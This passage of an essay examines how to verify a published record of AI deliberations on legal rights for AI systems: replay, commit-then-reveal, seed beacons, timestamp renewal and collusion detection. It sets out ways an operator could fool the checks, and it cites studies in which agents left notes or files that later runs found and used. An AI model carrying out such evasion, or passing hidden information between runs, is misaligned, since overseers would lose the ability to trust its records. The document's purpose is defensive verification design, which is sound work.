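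CoIn addresses a related problem in billing. Customers pay for hidden reasoning tokens, so a company could inflate its bills by adding tokens that the model never wrote. Under CoIn, the company divides the reasoning into blocks and converts each token and its block into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. It then hashes the embeddings into a Merkle tree and gives the root to a trusted auditor.

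When a customer asks for a check, the auditor requests the embeddings for some randomly chosen tokens and uses Merkle proofs to confirm that they belong to the tree. The auditor then uses two small neural networks to assess whether each token fits its block and whether the block is relevant to the answer. The auditor can do this without reading most of the reasoning.

Sun and colleagues report an average detection rate of up to 94.7 percent when there were three fake tokens for every real one. When only 10 percent of the tokens were forged, the rate fell to 40.1 percent. Genuine reasoning can also look fake, because models often explore ideas that contribute nothing to the answer. The network that compares blocks with answers wrongly rejected about 12 percent of genuine blocks.

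Unlike a company that inflates its bills, a deliberation's operator would want to remove embarrassing reasoning, which CoIn isn't designed to detect. If the operator deleted the objection before building the tree, the remaining tokens would all be genuine and relevant to the answer, and the Merkle proofs would pass. Few researchers work on such problems. In the review by Zhou and colleagues, only about 13 percent of the 120 studies focused on whether AI services deliver what they promise, on their availability and cost, or on accountability.

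Replay would be a better check, because the hidden reasoning is part of the model's output and a laboratory that runs the model exactly as the operator did will get all of it. If the operator logged a hash of the full reasoning with each transcript, the laboratory could confirm that nothing was missing without publishing the text.

Publishing the reasoning would be better still, since people could criticize it. Even if the reasoning were ten times as long as the transcripts, it would add only about 420 gigabytes to the record, which fits on an inexpensive disk. Companies often hide reasoning because competitors could use it to train their own models. That may justify withholding it from paying customers, but it is a poor reason to withhold it from a public that is deciding whether to accept a new constitution.

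## Can claimed independent reruns be shown to have run separately?

The operator also claims that its 20 reruns, which all recommended legal rights for AI systems, ran separately. This is easier to test than the claim that the record is complete, because the reruns are in the record. If the model's outputs can be reproduced exactly and the operator can't choose the seeds, outsiders can test the claim well, even if all 20 ran on one machine. The claim is much harder to test if the model could search the web or use other outside tools.

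### How 20 agreeing reruns can mislead

An operator claiming 20 independent runs could run the deliberation once and have a model paraphrase the result 19 times. It could run all 20 but secretly add the first run's conclusion to the inputs of the others. Or it could do 200 separate runs and publish 20 that agree. Suppose the model recommends legal rights in half of its separate runs but, when given an earlier run's conclusion, reaches the same one nine times in ten.

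| What the operator did | Chance that all 20 published reruns recommend rights |
|---|---|
| Ran 20 separately | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| Ran one and showed its conclusion to the other 19 | About 1 in 15 |
| Ran one and paraphrased it 19 times | 1 in 2 |
| Ran 200 separately and published 20 that agreed | Almost certain |

The operator could even hide that the model usually recommends the opposite by choosing from 200 runs. If the model favored legal rights in only one run in ten, the operator would get at least 20 favorable runs slightly more than half the time.

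Readers can't reliably tell from the transcripts whether a model was run several times or one run was paraphrased. A good paraphrase changes every sentence, and separate runs of one model often repeat the same arguments.

### Commit-then-reveal

If rivals performed the reruns, they could avoid copying one another by each uploading encrypted results that would be decrypted only after everyone had submitted. Mathematicians used a version of this procedure in February 2026 to test AI systems. *First Proof* (2026) posed ten research questions whose answers the mathematicians knew but had not published. According to Scientific American, they uploaded encrypted proofs that would decrypt just before midnight on 13 February. Nobody could copy the proofs during the test, and the mathematicians couldn't secretly revise them after seeing what the AI systems had written.

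Suppose that 20 laboratories each run the deliberation once:

1. Each laboratory joins its transcripts, its name and a long random string, and publishes the hash.
2. Once all 20 hashes are in the log, each laboratory publishes its transcripts and string.
3. Anyone can recompute the hashes and compare.

A laboratory that wants to copy another's transcripts sees only hashes until it is too late to copy. Each hash must cover the laboratory's name as well as its transcripts and string, because a laboratory could otherwise publish a rival's hash as its own, wait for the rival to reveal its transcripts and string, and then reveal the same ones. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses commit-then-reveal in a network of computers that check one another's language-model outputs, where a checker could otherwise copy another's result to avoid the work.

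Two laboratories can defeat the procedure by exchanging transcripts before either publishes a hash. An operator that performs all 20 reruns has every transcript from the start, so its 20 hashes would be no evidence that the reruns ran separately.

### Making each party do its own work

Blockchain engineers have also tried to prevent copying between willing partners. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) describes TrueBit, a system that pays strangers to do computations too large for a blockchain. A solver posts an answer, and others can repeat the work and challenge it. If someone does, the two sides narrow their dispute to one small step, as in Verde.

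Checking takes effort, and nearly every answer is correct, so checkers are tempted to skip the work, a problem known as the verifier's dilemma. TrueBit counters this by making solvers occasionally submit wrong answers and paying a large prize to whoever finds one. The universities that replay a deliberation's transcripts could face the same temptation. If almost all the transcripts are genuine, a university could mark every one "pass" without running the model and almost always be right. Each university's share should therefore secretly include a few forged transcripts.

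One person can also join TrueBit under many names, which is called a Sybil attack. TrueBit discourages this by shrinking the total prize as more people claim it, but this makes earnings hard to predict. Koch and Reitwießner (2018), in *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit*, propose giving each task to several randomly chosen solvers instead. Each solver has to supply a proof of independent execution, an idea from Justin Drake's forum post *Proof of independent execution* (2018). The protocol works roughly like this:

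1. The system picks *k* solvers at random from a pool. Each has paid a deposit.
2. Each solver picks a random string and hashes it with its account address to get a secret.
3. While doing the computation, the solver takes a snapshot of the computer's state after every step. It hashes each snapshot together with the secret and builds a Merkle tree from the results.
4. The solver publishes the root, a commitment to its answer and one leaf of the tree, with a Merkle proof. The root determines which leaf, so the choice is meant to be random.
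5. For a set period, anyone who can state a solver's secret receives half of its deposit, and the solver loses all of it. Taking a deposit as a punishment is called slashing.
6. The solvers then reveal their random strings and answers. Anyone can challenge an answer or the snapshot behind a published leaf.

Suppose solver B wants to copy solver A. A's answer alone isn't enough, because B also needs a tree with B's own secret hashed into every leaf. A could send B all the snapshots, but Koch and Reitwießner assume that this would take more resources than repeating the computation. B could instead tell A the secret and let A build the tree, but then A could report B anonymously and collect half of B's deposit. Koch and Reitwießner conjecture that there is no other way to cheat.

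However, because the root determines which leaf is selected, B could cheat by trial and error, as with proofs of random parts of a run. It could compute only the first snapshot, fill the other leaves with random numbers, and keep changing one of those numbers until the root pointed to the first leaf. With 10,000 snapshots, this would take about 10,000 attempts, which a laptop can make in under a second. A public beacon should select several leaves instead. *Flow* (2019) describes another blockchain that uses a proof based on intermediate states to stop its computers from copying results.

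Random selection gives further protection. If no outsider challenges it, a false answer succeeds only if the attacker controls all *k* chosen solvers. If the attacker owns at most one account in *r*, the chance of this is at most 1/*rᵏ*. For example, if the attacker owns 10 of 60 accounts and the system picks two solvers, the chance that the attacker controls both is 10/60 × 9/59, or 2.5 percent, just under the limit of 1/36, or 2.8 percent. With three solvers, the limit falls to 1/216, or about 0.46 percent.

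### When one operator owns every solver

None of this works if the operator of the deliberation owns all the solvers. Then *r* is 1, so the limit on the operator's chance of success is 100 percent however many solvers there are. Slashing doesn't deter the operator either, because it won't report itself.

The owner can run the deliberation just once and hash each snapshot with 20 different secrets. For 10,000 short snapshots, making 20 valid trees takes about 400,000 hashes, which is again less than a second's work. Drake at first believed the secrets would prevent this, but when a reader asked why an owner couldn't do the computation once and attach several secrets, Drake agreed that it could.

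Wong, Ciampi and Sarkar (2026), in *Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference*, look for models whose computations cannot be reused. In their blockchain, miners compete by answering users' queries with a public model, and the model's random choices depend on the latest block, which nobody can know far in advance. Wong et al. call a model computationally independent if no amount of earlier work, even on the same prompt, makes a run with fresh randomness much quicker.

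Wong and colleagues argue that a common type of image-generating model has this property. Runs of a language model on the same prompt normally begin with identical calculations, so the researchers add a little noise to the numbers that represent the prompt. In tests on GPT-2, the intermediate results of paired runs always differed by more than their threshold for reuse, and the texts diverged within about five tokens more than 99 percent of the time. They acknowledge that this limited evidence does not establish the property for language models.

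The operator of a deliberation probably can't prove that it ran it 20 separate times. But it can show that each text is what the model produces from the agreed inputs and a seed the operator didn't choose, which would be more useful to the public.

### A protocol for 20 reruns

The protocol below is a new combination of existing parts, and nobody has tested it as a whole. The closest published design is NoCherry, which Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026) present in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*. NoCherry lets outsiders audit a private dataset. The owner registers the hashes of all its items with several independent servers, and a beacon value published a few seconds later determines which items the owner must reveal. For reruns, the beacon would determine the seeds instead:

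1. The operator registers the hash of the model, the software and settings, the complete starting inputs and the number of reruns. It also registers the rule that determines the inputs to later sessions, the rule for counting the results, and which future beacon value it will use.
2. The log's witnesses sign a root that covers this registration before the beacon value appears.
3. Everyone computes the seeds from the beacon value. For example, the seed for session 5 of rerun 7 is the hash of the registration, the beacon value and the numbers 7 and 5.
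4. The operator runs all 20 reruns. It logs the hash of each transcript as soon as the session ends but publishes the texts only after the last rerun has finished.
5. Verifiers check that every session received only the agreed starting inputs and earlier transcripts from its own rerun, as the registered rule requires.
6. Verifiers replay every session with its assigned seed, or check a proof of inference for it. If any session is missing or fails, its rerun counts against the operator's conclusion.

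Step 5 takes little compute because it only requires comparing files. Replaying all 20 reruns at $3 per million tokens would cost about $630,000 if each is as large as the main record, or $600 if each has only 1,000 sessions. Greedy decoding uses no seeds, so the beacon's values would go into the inputs instead.

With exact replay, the protocol would defeat the frauds described earlier:

| Attempted fraud | What happens |
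|---|---|
| Paraphrase one run 19 times | Replay fails because the model doesn't produce the paraphrases from the assigned seeds |
| Feed one run's conclusion to the others | Verifiers find the extra input, or replay without it produces different text |
| Run 200 and publish 20 that agree | The other 180 have the wrong seeds, so they can't replace any of the registered reruns |
| Repeat a run until it gives the desired answer | The same inputs and seed produce the same text every time |

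The protocol depends on nobody knowing the beacon value in advance. An operator who knew it could slightly reword the registration thousands of times, run the model on the resulting seeds and register the version that gave the output they liked best. *Verifiable Random Sampling* (2026) notes that if everyone who runs a beacon is corrupt, users have no guarantee that its values are fresh.

NoCherry uses drand, a beacon run jointly by several organizations. Karamuk and colleagues explain that these organizations can't choose drand's output, because each round has only one valid value, but enough of them could conspire to learn it early. An operator could reduce the risk by hashing together a pulse from CURBy and a drand value due a minute later. The operator would then need help from both groups to learn the seeds before registering, because people who controlled only CURBy could choose its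 pulse but would not yet know the drand value, and people who controlled only drand could not predict CURBy's pulse.

### Trying out prompts and abandoning registrations

The operator can still test different wordings of the question privately before registering one. Suppose the model favors legal rights in half of the reruns with a neutral wording, but in 97 percent with a slanted one. If the operator registers the slanted wording, the chance that all 20 reruns favor legal rights is more than half. Verifiers would correctly report that the reruns were separate, but the public would still get a misleading picture of the model's views.

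The best remedy is to let people other than the operator write the question. Supporters and opponents of legal rights could each submit 50 wordings, and the beacon's output could determine which one each rerun uses. The operator could still test all 100 in advance, but would have no control over which were used.

It could also register the same deliberation many times and publish only the most favorable version. If the model recommends legal rights in half of its runs, a set of 20 reruns has about a 2 percent chance of producing 15 or more in favor. If 50 such sets are registered, the chance that at least one reaches 15 is 65 percent. Karamuk and colleagues calculate the same effect for data audits. If ten of a dataset's 1,000 items are bad and the audit samples 10 percent of the dataset, the owner has a 35 percent chance of escaping detection in one attempt and an 88 percent chance of escaping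 at least once in five.

NoCherry guards against this by having the parties agree on a name beforehand. Each server accepts only one registration under that name, and the audit counts only if every required server has accepted the same registration. This works as long as at least one required server is honest.

The auditors also have to ask the servers what the owner registered, rather than rely on the receipts the owner chooses to forward. Otherwise an owner that disliked its draw could blame a server failure and start again under a new name. This excuse could be believable because in one of Karamuk and colleagues' tests, only 39 of 70 registrations reached all three servers in time. In a deliberation, the operator could avoid most such failures by registering a day before the beacon value is due.

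A fixed name offers no protection if the courts, newspapers and others who rely on the result will accept a deliberation registered under any other name.

### Agents that use outside tools

Models that can search the web or run programs can influence one another by leaving information where a later run will find it. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that this happened by accident. One AI agent used a shared version-control database to read the logs of earlier runs and another agent's unfinished solution. Other agents twice saved advice for future runs in their long-term memory. Later runs missed that advice only because they used different directories. The researchers had not explicitly forbidden this, and they stopped it by giving each run a fresh copy of the files with no shared history.

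Such leaks are hard to rule out afterwards unless the operator kept the right records. In *Scientific Agents* (2026), the researchers ran agents in containers, which are isolated workspaces on a server. The cloud service sometimes reused a container and cleared only its working directory, so installed programs and temporary files could pass from one run to the next. They found no sign that an agent had read another's results, but they had not logged the containers' IDs, so they couldn't tell which runs had shared one.

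Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, tested a less obvious way for one run to affect another. Run A asks an online service to change a stored value, but the change takes effect only after run B has started. When both runs used the same storage, A changed B's score in 150 of 200 pairs. This never happened when the runs had separate storage, or when the researchers waited for A's change and then reset the value. The researchers chose the delays, so the figures don't show how common such leaks are.

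Casheekar and Tangirala also reviewed the public documents for ten well-known tests of AI agents. Only three gave explicit evidence for counting the runs separately, while the other seven gave partial evidence. Their paper cites a report by the UK AI Security Institute in which one agent left instructions and files that later runs found and used.

Replay wouldn't reveal such a leak, because verifiers give the model the recorded search results. In *Search time Contamination*, researchers at Scale AI found that agents searching for answers to test questions sometimes retrieved pages that contained both the questions and the answers. The operator should therefore publish no transcripts until the last rerun ends, though it could still set up a web page containing the conclusion it wanted.

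It would be safer to cut the reruns off from the web and give them a fixed library of documents. The operator could register the hashes of the library and the search program along with the model, so verifiers could repeat every search. The model would miss anything published after the library was fixed, but a debate about legal rights doesn't need the latest news.

### Whether the runs need separate machines

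Once the inputs, seeds and tools are fixed and every session passes exact replay, physically separating the reruns adds almost nothing. The text of rerun 7 is then the result of a fixed calculation and would be the same if rerun 1 had never taken place. Both could run on the same GPU at the same time. The GPU could even process the shared starting inputs once and reuse the result in all 20 reruns. The operator would not have computed each rerun entirely from scratch, but the texts would be the same as if it had, and just as informative.

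An operator that controls the machine could still pass messages between the reruns. But any message that changed a transcript would make replay fail, and a message that changed nothing would be harmless. Running each rerun in a separate building would not prevent errors that all the runs share because they use the same model.

This argument requires exact replay. Any tolerance for rounding, as in Token-DiFR, gives the operator some room to steer rerun 7 towards rerun 1's conclusion. Physical separation also matters if the reruns use the live web, or if no outsider can replay the sessions or check a proof. In all these cases, the public needs to know who ran the model and on which machines.

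### Separate laboratories and attested machines

The most convincing alternative is to have other organizations do the reruns. First Proof's organizers made a similar change after their February test. Moskowitz writes in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that it was sometimes hard to tell how much of the work the AI had done and how much its human users had guided. For the second test, whose results came out in June 2026, the organizers ran every query themselves, and the people running them did not know which of the four AI systems they were using.

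An operator could use a beacon to choose 20 laboratories from a longer list and ask each to perform one rerun. The deliberation's critics should help write the list, so that the operator can't fill it with friends. A laboratory with a building and staff is harder to invent than a blockchain account, though 20 real laboratories might all depend on the same funder. The laboratories should run the model on their own machines, because if they all sent their questions to the operator's API, the operator would still control every answer.

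Laboratories might also collude. A common safeguard for outsourced computing is to pay two providers for the same task and compare their answers. Eisele, Eghtesad and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Outsourcing Computation via a Decentralized Market*, review one such scheme, which rewards the first provider to expose collusion by producing the colluders' contract. They point out that it doesn't deal with providers that trust each other enough to collude without a contract. Twenty machines with the same owner are an extreme case of such trust.

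*SERENE* (Esmaeili and Mtibaa, 2024) detects collusion from patterns of disagreement. The system sends an old task to workers who have not seen it before. If one returns an answer that differs from the earlier majority's but matches another worker's, the system flags possible collusion. It then groups the workers by how often they agree, and tests the groups on tasks where members of both once gave the same answer. Esmaeili and Mtibaa report that this can identify the colluders even when they make up 90 percent of the workers, provided at least two workers are honest.

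This approach requires honest laboratories to produce the same answer, so at least two of them would have to run each seed. If the model were exactly repeatable, one honest laboratory per seed would be enough, because a referee could settle any disagreement. All such schemes need at least one honest participant. Wang and colleagues rely on an honest majority of all the checkers in their network, Esmaeili and Mtibaa on two honest workers, and Teutsch and Reitwießner on one checker with a reason to challenge a false answer. If one operator performs and checks all the reruns, there may be no honest participant.

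Attested machines are more suitable when the operator refuses to share its weights with any laboratory. The attested program could accept only the registered inputs and assigned seed, and refuse all other connections. Its signature would then help show that the rerun ran separately, as well as where the record came from. But an operator that held the machines could extract a chip's key and forge the signature.

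The operator could make separate reruns much harder to fake by placing the machines in 20 laboratories and sending the encrypted weights there. It would then need an accomplice in a laboratory to extract a key, and verifiers could accept each laboratory's key for only one rerun. But the developer of a valuable closed model might refuse for fear that a laboratory would steal the weights.

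## Who can check the evidence, and for how long?

Anyone who doubts the record this year can question the witnesses, the laboratories and the chip makers, but a reader in 2126 will probably have only the files, protected by century-old cryptography. SHA-256, the hash function used in the examples so far, dates from 2001, and two of its most popular predecessors have already been broken.

### How MD5 and SHA-1 failed

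Ron Rivest designed the hash function MD5 in 1991. In 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues published a collision, two different inputs with the same hash. In 2008 researchers used about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles to prepare two certificates with the same MD5 hash. A certificate authority signed the harmless one, and its signature was also valid for the other. That second certificate would have let the researchers impersonate almost any website.

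SHA-1, from 1995, lasted a little longer. In 2005 Wang and two colleagues described a way to find collisions, but it took too much computing to carry out. In 2017 researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. The calculation took the equivalent of about 6,500 years on a single processor plus 110 years on a single GPU.

The public had years of warning in both cases, but may not always get any. In 2012 investigators found that the spyware Flame had used an MD5 collision to pass as a Microsoft update. The cryptographer Marc Stevens analysed the forged certificate and concluded that Flame's makers had used an unpublished form of the attack.

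It is still infeasible to write a different document with the same MD5 hash as one that someone else has already logged. Finding a collision is much easier, because the attacker chooses both inputs. An intruder who wants to change an old transcript therefore gains little from collisions, but the operator gains much more. The operator can prepare two versions of a transcript before logging either, publish one, and later claim that the log always held the other. Exact replay would limit this trick, because the named model would have to produce both versions from the same inputs and seed.

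### What fails and what survives

| What breaks | What a forger could do | What would still be good evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hash function | Prepare two transcripts with one hash, or open a commitment in two ways | Entries that verifiers can date to before anyone could find collisions |
| Signature scheme | Sign roots as the operator or a witness, or sign statements as a chip | Merkle proofs against a root printed in newspapers, and replay |
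| Proof system that a quantum computer can defeat | Prove that the model wrote a text it never wrote | Replay, and proofs that verifiers can date to before the break |

Some proofs of inference rely on elliptic-curve cryptography, whose secret keys a large quantum computer could recover. Others rely mainly on hash functions, which quantum computers weaken much less. Either kind of proof remains convincing after its cryptography is broken if verifiers have a reliable date showing that the proof existed before the break.

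### Renewing a timestamp

Old dates need fresh protection as the cryptography beneath them ages. In *Evidence Record Syntax*, which the IETF published in 2007 as RFC 4998, Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch set out a standard way to provide it. An archive looking after transcript 40,000 might proceed like this:

1. In 2026 a timestamp authority signs the log's root and the date, using an elliptic-curve signature. Call the result T1.
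2. In 2027 experts begin to distrust that signature scheme. The archive hashes T1, and an authority signs the hash and the new date with a stronger scheme. This is T2.
3. In 2050 experts begin to distrust SHA-256. The archive takes a newer hash function and hashes the whole transcript, along with T1, T2 and the transcript's inclusion proof. An authority signs the result, which is T3.

A reader in 2100 checks the evidence from newest to oldest. T3 shows that the transcript and the older evidence existed in 2050, when SHA-256 was still sound, so the match between the transcript and the root is genuine. T2 shows that T1 existed in 2027, when nobody could forge its signature. The transcript therefore existed in 2026.

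Suppose that the archive skips step 2, and that in 2030 somebody learns to forge elliptic-curve signatures. In 2031 the operator writes a new transcript, builds a new root and forges a T1 dated 2026. If an authority timestamps this T1 in 2032, the new timestamp shows that T1 existed in 2032, but nobody can tell whether it is six years older. The archive has to renew the timestamp before signatures can be forged, because renewing it afterward can't restore the lost certainty.

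The third step needs the full text, because a new hash of an old SHA-256 hash would have the same weakness. One computer could rehash the transcripts in a minute or two. Rehashing the 385 terabytes of proofs that FlashProve would generate for the whole record would take it about nine days at 500 megabytes a second. Both jobs are manageable once every few decades, but somebody has to remember to do them, and keep paying for them, long after the operator has lost interest.

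### What AI found in 2026

The lifetimes of cryptographic methods became much harder to predict this year. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) described two attacks that Anthropic researchers had found with a Claude model. One weakened HAWK, a signature scheme under consideration as a NIST standard. By the figures in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (Aumasson, 2026), attacking the HAWK-512 version now takes at most a millionth of the work its designers intended. According to *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026), HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and its designers have since withdrawn it.

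The other attack breaks seven of the ten rounds of AES-128, which an operator might use to encrypt passages it expects to erase. The attack does not break the full cipher, and Aumasson suggests that the model's failure to find a stronger attack may be the more significant result. Hash functions such as SHA-256 belong to the same branch of cryptography as AES.

In November Anthropic published a quantum attack on the lattice mathematics that underlies ML-DSA, NIST's newer signature standard. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, estimates that the attack would need far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations to break even the weakest version of ML-DSA. It also warns that the attack will probably improve, and recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics and building systems so that people can replace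 a scheme quickly.

The most worrying results are still secret. On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but said they saw no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and said that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected.

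Nobody has officially named the weak methods. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He bases this on a list of methods that the National Security Agency (NSA) wants its audience to look for. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already preferred other methods. According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier has since heard from a reliable source that one such curve, P-256, was broken. To a cryptographer, "broken" may mean merely that an attack takes less work than the designers promised.

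If Valsorda is right, much of the evidence described so far is at risk. Log witnesses commonly sign with Ed25519, which uses one of these curves, and Intel's attestation statements use P-256. The randomness beacon drand relies on a related method that is also on the list. Anyone who recovered drand's secret key could calculate its future values, which is another reason to combine drand with CURBy when assigning seeds to the reruns.

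The listed methods don't include hash functions, so the Merkle trees appear to be safe for now. An operator starting a deliberation today should still avoid elliptic-curve signatures unless it pairs them with something else. In October NIST set 2031 as a milestone for replacing quantum-vulnerable signatures and 2035 as the final cutoff, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*. NIST now plans to publish a faster timetable, Soghoian reports.

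### An operator with stronger AI than its verifiers

An AI company that ran a deliberation could know of a weakness that no verifier knew about, as Anthropic and OpenAI did before they reported their findings. If the weakness let the company forge the witnesses' signatures, it could show the public a second history without any accomplices, and readers' software would accept it.

Readers could still detect the forgery. A library that acts as a witness keeps its own list of the roots it has signed, and forging its signature doesn't add a false root to that list. Anyone who asked the library directly or compared the root with a newspaper would discover the fraud. Witnesses could also use SLH-DSA, a NIST-approved signature scheme that relies only on a hash function. Its signatures are long, at 7,856 bytes for one common version, but eight witnesses signing a root every hour for two months would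 produce only 92 megabytes. To forge a signature, an operator would then have to break a hash function, and hash functions have so far resisted attack best.

Newer and more elaborate constructions are better targets for attack. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Naskrecki (2026) used AI agents to look for flaws in published designs, and eight of the designs failed. One was a commitment scheme that let a commitment be opened to any message. An operator who had used it to commit to the rule "majority" could later have opened the commitment to "unanimous", and only someone who knew of the flaw would have objected. Verifiers can run such searches too, so they should insist on old methods that have withstood heavy attack, and on a long delay before a newly announced method is used for anything important.

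Secret discoveries also undermine renewal, which must happen before the break. The public can date a break only if it learns when someone first knew of the weakness. Anthropic and OpenAI aren't publishing exact discovery timelines, and Soghoian asks whether the NSA knew of the weaknesses before the companies did. A cautious verifier would have to treat a signature made with an affected method as doubtful from some unknown date, unless a newspaper, a second signature scheme or many independent copies support it.

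Stronger AI undermines replay less than any other check. An AI that is better at breaking codes can't change what a published model writes from given inputs and a seed that the operator didn't choose. The operator's advantage should also shrink with time, since verifiers in 2030 will probably have better models than the operator had in 2026. They can use those models to look for flaws the operator might have exploited, but by then the new constitution may have been in force for years.

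### Keeping the transcripts

A root is 32 bytes long and contains none of the reasoning. If every copy of the transcripts disappears, people in 2126 can confirm that a record existed but not what it said, just as if the operator had never published the transcripts.

The usual protection is to have many institutions keep copies. Libraries in the LOCKSS program (the name stands for "lots of copies keep stuff safe") compare hashes of their files and repair any copies that have decayed. If 20 libraries each have an even chance of losing the record within a century, and the losses are independent, the chance that all 20 lose it is about one in a million. The losses won't be fully independent if the libraries use the same cloud company, or if one government can order them all to delete the record.

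The Merkle tree is useful even after some of the records are lost. Someone who has only transcript 40,000 and its 640-byte inclusion proof can still check the transcript against the root. If transcript 40,000 is missing, its hash will identify a genuine copy found later.

Preserving the text of a record is easier than preserving the ability to replay the computation, which also requires the weights, the software and a machine that does arithmetic in the same way. An H100 is unlikely to work in a century. A model that uses only whole numbers could be replayed on any future computer, because the order of additions doesn't affect whole-number results. An operator with a secret model could deposit the weights with several archives, to be opened after 30 years, when they will probably have lost their commercial value. Attestation may become impossible to check sooner than the other evidence, since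 it depends on manufacturers' keys and sometimes on their services, one of which Intel shut down in 2025.

### How many voters check their votes

Even while the cryptography is sound, few people may use it. The best evidence of this comes from verifiable voting systems. They typically publish every ballot in encrypted form, give each voter a code for finding their own ballot, and prove that the announced total matches the published ballots.

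Takoma Park, Maryland, used such a system for its city election in 2009. About 1,700 people voted, and fewer than 100 looked up their codes online. Since 2013, Estonians who vote online have been able to use a phone to check that the server received their vote correctly. In the elections up to 2019, roughly 3 to 5 percent of them did so.

Some of the difficulty comes from the design of the systems. In a study published in 2014, Acemyan, Kortum and colleagues at Rice University asked 37 people to vote with three verifiable systems. Across the three, participants succeeded in only 58 percent of their attempts to cast a ballot, and checking the ballot afterwards is harder.

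People also miss errors that need no cryptography to detect. In a 2020 study, Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues had 241 people in Michigan vote on machines that secretly changed one choice on each printed ballot. Without special prompting, 40 percent looked over the printout and 6.6 percent told a poll worker that something was wrong. In some groups that received spoken reminders and carried a written list of their choices, more than two-thirds reported the error.

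Even low figures like these can catch widespread fraud. If 4 percent of voters check their votes, and someone alters 100 votes without knowing who will check, there is a 98 percent chance that at least one altered vote gets checked. That voter then has to persuade officials that the machine was wrong and that she didn't misremember her vote.

A deliberation is easier to check than a vote. Only the voter knows how she voted, so nobody else can check her vote for her, but the transcripts of a deliberation are public, so one university can check all of them for everyone. A reader who finds two conflicting roots with the operator's signature can also show them to anybody. The fact that few voters check their votes is therefore weak evidence that fraud in a deliberation would go unnoticed, but much stronger evidence that most people would accept or reject the record without checking anything themselves.

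### An election lost with a key

Experts have trouble with these systems too. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main professional body for cryptographers, elects its officers with a verifiable voting system called Helios. In 2025 it split the decryption key among three trustees and required all three parts to decrypt the result. One trustee, Moti Yung, lost his part, and Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* reports that the association had to annul the election. heise online's *WTF* remarks that the cryptographers evidently considered collusion a much greater danger than locking themselves out.

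For the new election, the association required only two of the three parts. If each trustee has a 2 percent chance of losing a key, the chance of losing the result falls from 5.9 percent to 0.12 percent, but two trustees can now collude to decrypt votes. The same choice arises for anything sealed in a deliberation, such as a secret model's weights or reasoning that the operator will publish later. Over 30 years, trustees will retire and die, so a lost key is probably a greater risk than collusion. An archive should therefore split each key among many trustees and require perhaps half of them to decrypt.

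### The German ruling on voting machines

In the 2005 German parliamentary election, about two million people voted on computers made by the Dutch company Nedap. Two of them, the political scientist Joachim Wiesner and his son Ulrich, challenged the result. On 3 March 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that using the machines had been unconstitutional.

The court read the constitution as requiring elections to be public, which meant citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting reliably and without specialist knowledge. The machines stored votes only electronically, so a voter couldn't tell whether the machine had recorded her choice. The court held that official testing and security seals could not make up for this. It let the election result stand because it had no evidence of errors or tampering. It did not rule out machines that also keep a record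 people can check, such as a paper one.

The ruling concerns elections, and a deliberation that only advises voters is not an election. If Germans read the AI systems' case for legal rights and then voted on the constitution with paper ballots, they could still check the vote, which is the step that would bind them. The court's reasoning would apply much more directly if the deliberation's conclusion took effect without a vote.

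### Rival experts or everyone

One view is that a few expert verifiers are enough if they are rivals. People already fly in aircraft whose safety calculations they can't follow. If the record is public, supporters and opponents of legal rights can each hire a laboratory, and one honest laboratory can expose a forgery that the rest have missed or ignored. Others could also refute an expert's false alarm by repeating the calculation.

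Switzerland offers some support for this view. In 2019 Swiss Post released the source code of its planned voting system, and the researchers Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague soon found a flaw that would have let an insider change votes and still produce a valid proof. Three outsiders were enough to protect every voter, but the system had already been through official review, so the public had been relying on experts who were wrong. Swiss Post has since replaced the system. Baloglu, Bursuc and colleagues (2025) consider the new one among the most advanced in political use, but argue that it still needs machine-checked proofs and better protection against a corrupt setup component.

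The opposing view is that a constitution needs the consent of people who dislike the outcome. People who lose a paper-ballot election can watch the count, but people who lose because of an AI deliberation would have to be told by specialists that the hashes match, and could reasonably wonder who chose the specialists. In practice, they could not check the hashes themselves without trusting a computer. The engineer Ken Shirriff took almost 17 minutes to work through one of the 64 rounds of SHA-256 with pencil and paper. At that speed, checking that transcript 40,000 is in the log would take about six years of full-time work.

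Rival experts are good enough for detecting fraud, and requiring every citizen to understand the mathematics would rule out all of the methods in use. But the operator could make some of the steps easy to follow with little extra work. Colorado's election officials roll ten-sided dice in public to choose which ballots to audit. The deliberation's 25 sampled transcripts could be chosen the same way, and citizens drawn by lot could take printed copies to laboratories of their choice and watch the replay. They would still be trusting the laboratories' computers, but they would have seen that the operator chose neither the transcripts nor the laboratories. If a conclusion is to bind people, it should become law only after a vote that anyone can watch being counted.

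### Asking an AI to check

An AI assistant could narrow the gap between experts and readers with no training, who could ask it to download the record, rebuild the tree, compare the root with the one printed in a newspaper, replay the transcript behind a quotation and explain any mismatch. The assistant should run the checking software instead of judging the transcripts by reading them, because the two models that Dai and colleagues asked to spot false records often rejected faithful ones.

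The reader must then trust the assistant, its developer and her own device. If the operator is a large AI company, it may have built the assistant that many readers use, and it would in effect be checking itself. Using assistants from several rival companies, including one in another country and one with published weights, would greatly reduce this problem.

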